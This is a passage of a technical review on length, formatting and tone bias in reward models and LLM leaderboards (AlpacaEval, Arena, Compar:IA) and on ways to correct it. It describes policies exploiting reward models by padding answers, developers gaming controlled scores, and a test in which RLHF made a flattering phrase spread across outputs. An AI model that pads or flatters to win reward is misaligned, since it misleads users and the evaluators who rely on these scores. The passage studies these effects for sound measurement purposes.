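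The evidence comes mostly from models that write out their reasoning on maths problems. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. A corrected version, Dr. GRPO, limited this growth and made wrong responses substantially shorter on test problems. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the spread of rewards in each group, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect on length small in GRPO, because good and bad responses usually contribute about equally to each update.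 It considers the effect larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the probabilities of whole responses.

In chat, dividing by length could have the opposite effect. If the reward model favours long answers, they will have positive advantages more often, and dividing by length reduces how strongly training reinforces each of their tokens. Removing the division could then make answers grow faster, so a correction that shortens wrong answers in maths needs a separate test in chat.

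Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the algorithm's formula does not include it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the software may have contributed to the growth they measured. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because outputs did not get longer when they ran PPO with a reward model that was trained to recognise harmless answers and tended to give slightly lower scores to longer ones (a correlation of about −0.3).

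### Newer and larger models

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Llama-2 13B to check whether a larger model would depend less on length. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than the 7B version's, which suggests that model size was not the main obstacle on these datasets. They did not report a new decomposition for the 13B model.

More recent experiments test whether a policy can improve without writing more. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that standard GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length, while a method that rescales the reward to discourage unnecessary length kept it almost unchanged (1,171 tokens before training and 1,178 after) and raised the model's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 77.2 to 92.8. Greater average length cannot explain this gain, though an AI judge could have rewarded formatting or tone. The results may differ from the Llama-7B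 results on web questions because of the better starting model, the reward model, the prompts or the method. The experiment does not separate these factors.

A longer answer can also keep its advantage after a correction for length. *GIFT* (2025) compared a new training method with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The new method's answers were longer, averaging 4,291 tokens against GRPO's 2,203 for the smaller model and 3,327 against 2,369 for the larger. Its length-controlled win rates were also higher, at 48.8% against 35.3% for the smaller model and 61.4% against 53.1% for the larger. The answers grew even though the researchers had divided the learned reward by the square root of length to counter its bias toward long answers. The smaller model's extra 2,000 tokens may not be worth reading if the regression behind the win rate does a poor job of removing the effect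 of length.

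## Comparing models when length and formatting differ

A developer comparing two finished models often has only a win rate, which a model can raise by writing longer answers. Statistical controls estimate what the win rate would have been if the two models' answers had matched in length or formatting. They use existing answers and verdicts, so they need no access to a reward model. The estimates are less reliable because long and short answers usually differ in other ways too.

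### Raising a win rate by asking for detail

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. An AI judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much the prompt could change a model's AlpacaEval win rate. They told six models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give detail. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, almost the same as an older GPT-4 at 15.8%, but it scored 24.4% when told to give detail.

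Some of the added detail may have been useful, so bias may not explain the whole swing. But a ranking that changes with one sentence in the prompt is a poor guide to which model is better. AlpacaEval did not originally control for length because human annotators also favoured longer answers. According to Dubois and colleagues, its later use as a public leaderboard showed that models could exploit the judge's length bias far more than they could probably have exploited people's.

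### Subtracting the length term

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

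The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model term is the general difference in strength. In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others.

The tanh function makes extra length matter less and less. The tanh value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.995 for one three standard deviations longer, so tripling the difference increases the length term by less than a third.

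To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose the full regression gives a model a 60% chance of winning on one instruction, a log-odds of 0.405. If φ is 0.4 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length contributes 0.30. Removing it leaves a log-odds of 0.105, or a 53% chance of winning. If the answer were instead one standard deviation shorter, removing the length term would add 0.30 and raise the estimate to 67%.

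Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other terms separately for each model. A new entry therefore leaves existing scores unchanged, and each model's length coefficient comes from variation among its own answers. The coefficient shows whether the model did better on the instructions where it wrote more than the baseline, after allowing for difficulty. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the equal-length estimate is an extrapolation, with the same weakness as a length bucket that holds answers from only one model.

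### How much the control changed

The table gives win rates in per cent for each prompt, before control (raw) and after it.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
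| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the verbose and concise prompts shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost vanished. The effect was weaker for the other four models. Claude 2.1's gap went from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Their controlled win rates are higher overall, so these gaps are smaller in relative terms. Dubois and colleagues measure the gaps this way, and found that the average relative spread across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise may leave out something the user needed.

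The control mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open Mistral model that used DPO training and best-of-16 sampling wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, since their developers could target AlpacaEval.

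The new ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is suggestive but could be chance. The result supports the claim that the length control made an AI judge agree better with people, but people have length biases of their own, and the site did not yet adjust its votes for length.

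Simpler corrections did almost as well. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference gave a correlation of 0.96. Averaging the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones gave 0.95, but this average becomes unstable when one of the two groups is small. The regression's result can also still be read as an ordinary win rate, because a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%.

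### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from the research group behind the site, introduced a version that also includes four features of the answers: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between answers A and B,

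$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

which LMSYS then normalises so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens the relative difference is 0.33, while for 500 and 520 it is 0.02.

AlpacaEval's regression has a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena's has one coefficient per feature, shared by all models. Each coefficient depends on which other features are in the regression.

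| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | — | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | — | — | — |

If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning. Between equally strong models, that gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. Lists have a much larger coefficient when the regression leaves out length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

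The next table shows how some well-known models of the time moved. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Raw rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus rose eight places with the control for markdown but only two with the control for length, although length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's adjustment depends on both the coefficient and how much its answers differ from its opponents' in that feature, so Opus probably used little markdown. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stayed sixth in the LMSYS overall ranking and rose only from fourth to third on the subset of hard prompts.

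### Adding tone, and what Arena uses now

By 2025 newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, so its operators added the number of emoji and the tone of each conversation to the control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). A Gemini model labelled the tone from very negative to very positive.

Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Emoji had almost no association with votes (−0.004). The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. When the regression included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Tone is hard to separate from what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to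 insult them.

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry ranking. In July 2026, the site's data included both raw and style-controlled rankings for text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made the uncontrolled ranking the default for models with web search, because style affects votes on those models differently. This implies that the controlled ranking was already the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two corrections unrelated to style for votes from one-model chats that had been converted to comparisons. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns.

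Teams that want to apply the same control to their own comparisons can use *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, which includes an example of the style-controlled leaderboard.

### Formatting, length and vocabulary in French votes

The most detailed analysis of this kind uses votes from Compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. Zilinskas and colleagues took 137,293 votes in which a user of the French-language service had picked a winner, and reconstructed the text each user had seen when voting, leaving out any later turns.

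They added formatting, length and language features to the Bradley-Terry regression. The language features include readability, sentence length and their moving-window measure of vocabulary variety. The table shows how much the odds of winning change when a feature differs by one standard deviation. The joint regression covers the 127,092 votes for which they had every measurement.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language |
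|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | — | — | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | — | — | +16.8% |

These effects on a single vote are modest: between equal models, 11% higher odds means a 52.6% chance of winning. The association with bold text shrinks as more features enter the regression because longer answers also contain more bold text, lists and headers, and the regression divides the shared association among them. The clearest example is lists, whose association is significant among the formatting features but not in the joint model. French voters may still prefer lists, but that preference cannot be separated from the effects of the other features using these votes.

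Much of the raw association between bold text and winning comes from differences between models, since the models that use more bold text also tend to win more. Bold text is associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression leaves out which model wrote each answer, but only 11.0% higher odds when it includes this.

Extra length helps less as answers get longer. Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes at the median answer length and found that a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers, but only 6.3% among the longer ones. The typical answer had 691 tokens. The shrinking effect fits the assumption behind AlpacaEval's tanh term, and it may explain why older studies of short answers found strong preferences for length.

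Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the joint model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds when the vote followed a single prompt and 3.1% higher odds when it followed several. Users who continue a conversation may have more evidence about each model, but because they chose to continue, their tasks may also differ from those of users who vote after one prompt. The association with length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and the change was not significant.

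Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The site's own leaderboard applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Many observers would find a ranking with GPT-5.3 at the top more plausible, but that expectation is based on other evaluations. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes, mainly the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability that covered 38 of the models.

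| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |

The figures are rank correlations. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks in the study, including these four, and controlling for everything lowered it on six. None of the differences is statistically clear. The index does not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it cannot show whether their large moves were justified. The results do not support the idea that a controlled ranking is closer to capability.

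### Does control remove real quality?

A length coefficient includes the effect of anything correlated with length in the votes, such as completeness. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through its reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length and then subtract it from the score of any model that writes long answers. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, Arena's coefficient of 0.249 equals 43 points per standard deviation. If half of the association comes from completeness, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer because they are more thorough would be rated about 22 points too low.

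The same may be true of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from instructional material. They also found that models that use more formatting have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This correlation could arise because better models organise their answers better, or because the voters whose choices determine the ratings simply like formatting.

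The case for controlling for length and formatting is that an uncorrected ranking rewards developers for making answers longer, and that AlpacaEval's ranking moved closer to human votes after the correction. The AlpacaEval result does not carry over to Arena or Compar:IA. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, which researchers could check against human votes, but Arena and Compar:IA adjust the human votes themselves, and there is no agreed standard for checking the result. Capability benchmarks are only a partial substitute, since a model can answer hard science questions well and still explain things badly. A ranking could become a better guide to useful chat answers while its correlation with FrontierMath falls.

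Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that neither the raw nor the adjusted ranking is a definitive measure of quality. They recommend publishing both side by side, with a statement of what the adjustment removes. Readers can then see from the gap how much a model's position depends on presentation. When they controlled for formatting alone, Mistral Large was third in one ranking and 24th in the other. When the gap is that large, the model's answers need a closer look before anyone calls the model overrated or unfairly demoted.

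This recommendation is also sound for developers, because the two win rates together are more informative than either alone. For example, a new model might win 60% of comparisons with the old one before control and 53% after it. If the controlled figure is well below 50%, the extra length probably accounts for the win, and someone should read a sample of the longer answers to see whether the added text was useful.

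Arena also measures the factual errors that style might hide. It argued in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since clear communication is part of a good answer, and that the deeper worry is a polished answer with errors. Its optional factuality ranking extracts checkable claims from answers, estimates the probability that each is true, and compares the averages for the two answers. The ranking gives these comparisons a 25% weight alongside human votes.

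The factuality score would penalize a long answer that wins votes with false details, but not one padded with true statements. An answer with one important claim that has a 60% chance of being right averages 0.60, but adding three obvious facts, each 99% likely to be right, raises the average to 0.89. As Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains, style control and factuality address the same concern in different ways, and a ranking that used only factuality would not correct for verbosity.

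An experiment could settle more of the dispute than either regression. A site could show the same answer with formatting to some users and without it to others, and compare how often it wins, as matched-pair tests do with AI judges. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments in September 2026. Such a trial would also need to measure what users understood, to tell whether formatting made the answer easier to read or users just liked how it looked.

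### Why the two arenas' coefficients are not comparable

In Arena's 2024 model, a response's odds of winning rise by 28% per standard deviation of length and 2% per standard deviation of bold text. In Compar:IA's joint model, the corresponding figures are 8% and 11%. These differences are not enough to conclude that French voters care less about length and more about bold text than Arena's voters do.

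The two regressions measure differences on different scales. Compar:IA's uses the raw difference, so 300 tokens against 600 counts the same as 1,300 against 1,600. Arena's uses the relative difference, which is 0.33 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. A standard deviation therefore means something different on each site, and no single factor converts between them.

They also include different features alongside length. Compar:IA's joint model includes the type-token ratio, which falls as answers get longer. That ratio has a large negative coefficient and accounts for part of what would otherwise appear as a length effect. When Zilinskas and colleagues used only length and the formatting features, as Arena does, length had the largest coefficient on Compar:IA too.

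The two sites' votes come from different users, languages, prompts and generations of models. Comparing the sites would require fitting one regression, with the same features and scaling, to the individual votes from both.

### Gaming a controlled score

A control that removes the reward for one kind of manipulation can make others possible. Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rejected the truncated answers. An unprotected regression attributed these losses to the answers' short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% for GPT-4 at equal length, although its raw win rate was 3.7%.

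Their remedy is a mild penalty on the size of the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This cut the attacked score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The attack as tested would not have helped a developer, because the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard scored between 30% and 50% with their answers intact. But it shows that the correction can inflate the scores of answers that nobody would want.

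The formula suggests a subtler weakness, which Dubois and colleagues did not test. If a model's answers were all longer than the baseline's by about the same large amount, its length term would hardly vary between instructions. The regression could not then separate a constant bonus for length from the model's strength, and the penalty on the length coefficient would push it towards attributing the bonus to strength.

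When an answer with headers is compared with one that has none, Arena's relative difference is 1, whether the first answer has one header or twenty. If voters like the nineteen extra headers, the control does not remove the advantage they give.

A single coefficient for all models can also reward brevity too much. Suppose a developer shortens a model's answers by one standard deviation, and this lowers its log-odds of winning by only 0.10 because most of the deleted text was padding. Arena's 2024 regression would add 0.249 to adjust for the shorter answers, so the model's controlled score would rise by 0.149, or about 26 points. That is fair if the shorter answers are better for readers, but the developer could keep cutting past that point and still gain as long as the adjustment exceeded the loss. There is no sign of this in AlpacaEval's results, where all six models had lower controlled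 scores when told to be concise.

Models can still exploit features that the regression leaves out. Arena added emoji and tone to its analysis only after models had become more expressive. Its four-feature control also omits vocabulary variety, which was more strongly associated with votes than bold text was in the French data. Training on votes could teach a model any of these habits. The same concern applies to automatic evaluators. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a ranking live since July 2026 uses reward models based on millions of user preferences.

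Some ways of gaming a leaderboard have nothing to do with style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined undisclosed private testing and selective score reporting on LMArena, and argued that unequal access to the site's data lets some developers overfit to the leaderboard. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* confirms that the site tests unreleased models and shares conversation data with their developers to help improve them. A developer that tests several versions and publishes the best can benefit from luck as easily in the style-controlled ranking as in the raw one. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its public release.

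Developers can check length-controlled scores by repeating the test that exposed the problem in AlpacaEval. They run the same model three times, asking for detail, asking for concision and asking for neither, then compare the controlled win rates. If the model scores clearly higher when asked for detail, reading the answers whose verdicts changed will show whether the judge rewarded useful detail or the control failed to remove some of the effect of length.

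## Correcting the reward model

A developer who finds that a reward model overvalues length or formatting can change the preference pairs, the training objective, the model's output scores or its internal activations. Any of these corrections can go too far. Overall accuracy can hide this, because losses on pairs where people preferred the longer answer may cancel gains on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy is therefore worth measuring separately on the two groups.

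### Balancing the preference pairs

The simplest change to the data is to remove pairs until length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by how much the two answers differed in length, in steps of 10 tokens. If the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, they dropped 100 of the 500. Given how often the longer answer won in each dataset, balancing must remove at least 11% of the pairs for web questions, 19% for technical questions and 26% for dialogue.

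Another correction, random pairing, adds comparisons to the reward model's training data. It takes an answer that lost its original comparison and marks it as better than an answer to a different prompt. For a question about boiling eggs, a poor answer about eggs beats a good answer about train tickets. Relevance determines the winner in these pairs, and length does little to predict it. The new pairs may slightly favour shorter answers, because their winners all lost their original comparisons, and losing answers tend to be shorter.

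The table shows the reward models trained on each version of the data and the PPO policies trained with them. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which simulated annotators preferred each policy to the standard one.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens per answer | Preferred to standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | — |
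| | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | — | — |
| | Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Technical questions | Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | — |
| | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| | Random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Dialogue | Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | — |
| | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| | Random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Balancing worked best on technical questions. The policy's answers were shorter than those of the SFT model, which averaged 203 tokens, and still beat standard PPO 57% of the time. A length bias in the simulated annotators cannot explain this result, since it would have favoured the longer answers.

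In dialogue, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, and the policy did worse than standard PPO. This may be because balancing equalises the number of pairs on each side but not how easy they are to learn, and the easy pairs have the most influence. On web questions, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides length. The paper gives no policy results for that reward model.

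Random pairing reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. However, the policy's technical answers were no shorter than before, and its dialogue answers were longer. Training only on the low-confidence pairs lowered accuracy on every dataset, and none of the resulting policies beat standard PPO.

The crudest equivalent of balancing for formatting is to delete every pair in which either answer contains the format. Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, and lost 57% of their pairs. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either format, but its accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in all four categories of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2. Deletion is more practical for a rare format such as emoji than for lists, which appear in a large share of answers.

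### Writing new pairs

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) had a language model write pairs of answers that differ in length or content, but not both. They call the method counterfactual data augmentation because it tests which answer would have won if the lengths had been different.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The language model rewrites each answer several times to about the length of the other, keeping its meaning. If the reward model reverses its preference in more than half of the new comparisons, its original choice probably depended on length. The method then adds training pairs that label B as better than a shortened version of A, which teaches the reward model to stop rewarding length. The language model also writes versions of A with the same length but worse content, for example with details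 removed. Training pairs that label A as better than these versions teach the reward model to reward content.

GPT-4o-mini wrote about 945,000 new comparisons from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. A separate classifier checked whether the rewrites had kept or changed the meaning as intended, and discarded fewer than 1% of them. The reward model used for diagnosis was length-biased on 47% of the original pairs. After filtering, about 412,000 pairs remained for training.

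The labels are a weakness of this method. A label that ranks B above a shortened A comes from a change in the preference of a reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and no person compared the two texts. If the preference changed for a bad reason, the error enters the training data.

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so the model no longer strongly preferred longer answers, but it did no better than guessing. Average accuracy on RewardBench was also near chance, at 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after, and accuracy on its chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

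The policy trained with this reward model nevertheless outperformed the one trained with the original. Its answers were 45% shorter, and against Llama-2-7B-chat its raw win rate was 32.6%, up from 28.5%, and its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, up from 19.0%. The improvement is surprising because the reward model scored close to chance on benchmarks. A possible explanation, which the experiments do not test, is that the answers a policy samples during PPO differ mostly in padding, which the new pairs address directly, while the benchmarks test other distinctions.

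The method requires full retraining in addition to the work of rewriting. When Kim and colleagues used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, accuracy on the Chatbot Arena test stayed at 24.8%.

### Two heads, one of them discarded

ODIN, a method from 2024, leaves the data alone and gives the length bias a separate place in the reward model. Most reward models end in a single output layer, or head, that produces the score. ODIN has a quality head and a length head on top of the same language model, and the sum of their outputs, $r_Q + r_L$, has to predict the preference labels through the usual Bradley-Terry formula. A further loss term separates the roles of the two heads:

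$$\left|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\right| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of training answers. Minimising this term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. When labellers favoured a longer answer because of its length, the length head can account for the label, so the quality head does not have to. ODIN then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone, as Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Their own two-head design also penalises overlap between the weights of the two heads.

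For example, a padded answer might score 0.4 on the quality head and 0.9 on the length head, while a concise one scores 0.6 and 0.2. The padded answer has the higher total, 1.3 to 0.8, which is consistent with a labeller having chosen it. Without the length head, the concise answer scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4.

A reward model can reduce the loss term without losing its length bias, because ρ pools answers to many different prompts. For example, it could lower the scores of all answers to coding questions, whose answers tend to be long, and so reduce the correlation while still scoring the longer answer to each question higher. Subtracting each prompt's average length and score before computing ρ would prevent this, but it requires several answers per prompt.

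ODIN's results vary. In Bu and colleagues' tests on web questions, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to −0.07 but also reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9%. In Kim and colleagues' test, the policy's answers became half as long and its raw win rate fell from 28.5% to 11.3%. ODIN did better in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which used it to choose the best of eight answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 71.4%, and the average chosen answer shrank from 148 tokens to 115. All three groups tested ODIN as a baseline for their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

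### Two heads for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-head design to formatting by replacing length with the number of bold words or list items. This worked less well for bold text than for lists, because fewer than 2% of the answers in their data contained bold text. If 1% of answers contain bold text, a batch of 128 has none about 28% of the time, which makes every count zero and the correlation undefined. If only one answer in the batch has bold text, the correlation depends entirely on that answer's score.

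To fix this, they sorted the training pairs so that those with the format appear together, and skipped the correlation term in batches that contain none. The table compares the reward models by how often they chose the formatted version of an answer over a plain copy, and by their accuracy on RewardBench after Zhang and colleagues removed pairs in which only one answer had the format. All the two-head rows use the same weight on the correlation term.

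| Correction | Chose bold | Chose list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted answers | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads, bold | 53.5% | — | 81.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| Two heads, bold, sorted | 52.5% | — | 97.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Two heads, lists | — | 55.0% | 92.7% | 67.9% | 76.3% | 84.8% |
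| Two heads, lists, sorted | — | 54.0% | 97.5% | 71.3% | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| Two heads, both, sorted | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Without sorting, the correction for bold text lowered accuracy on chat by 17 points. With sorting, it removed the bias with almost no loss of accuracy, and one reward model could be corrected for both formats at once. This is the best result for formatting among the retraining methods, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward model, so they did not show that the policy would use fewer lists.

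A team that reimplements the method should keep the quality head. The paper says at one point that the evaluation uses the other head, but this must be a mistake. Training makes that head's score rise with formatting, and the corrected models show almost no preference for formatting.

### Requiring similar scores at every length

A correlation of zero does not guarantee that reward is independent of length. If medium answers score high and both short and long ones score low, the correlation can be zero although length strongly affects the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter condition. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise any difference between the distributions of reward in different bins:

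$$\text{loss} = \text{ranking loss} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions. It compares their shapes as well as their averages, so it would detect a pattern where only medium-length answers score high.

The method is called causal regularisation because it aims for a reward model whose reward for an answer would stay the same if only the answer's length changed. Testing this directly requires rewriting answers so that only their length differs, which is hard to do. But if a reward model had this property and length were unrelated to quality, its rewards would have the same distribution at every length, and that can be checked with ordinary data. Meeting this condition does not prove that the reward model ignores length.

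Requiring the same reward distribution at every length is too strict when longer answers really are better on average. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, so long answers can still have a higher average reward if they are preferred more often.

For length, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the Alpaca data and trained policies with PPO. In their graphs, both versions reach higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. As λ increased, the reward model also ranked shorter answers higher among 50 samples per prompt. The paper does not tabulate these results, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

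To test for flattery, Wang and colleagues built preference data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the stricter version and to 19.8% with the version that treats preferred and rejected answers separately.

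The separate version was sometimes the worse choice. In a test on film reviews, it reduced the accuracy of sentiment labels from 70–78% to 55–69%, while the stricter version raised accuracy above 85%. A developer would need to try both. The method also needs enough answers of each length in every batch, since a distribution estimated from two or three answers is mostly noise.

### Subtracting the average reward for the length

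Developers who cannot retrain a reward model can still calibrate its scores. They estimate the average reward of answers at each length and subtract it from each answer's score. Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and answers of about that length average 1.5, while a short answer scores 1.2 and answers of about its length average 0.6. The adjusted scores are 0.5 for the long answer and 0.6 for the short one, so the short answer now ranks higher because it exceeds the average for its length by more.

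Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the average with locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve through the scores, giving most weight to answers of similar length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tested this on two small reward models using RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy and hard versions of each comparison. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy version and the plainer style in the hard one, so a reward model that ignores style should do about equally well on both.

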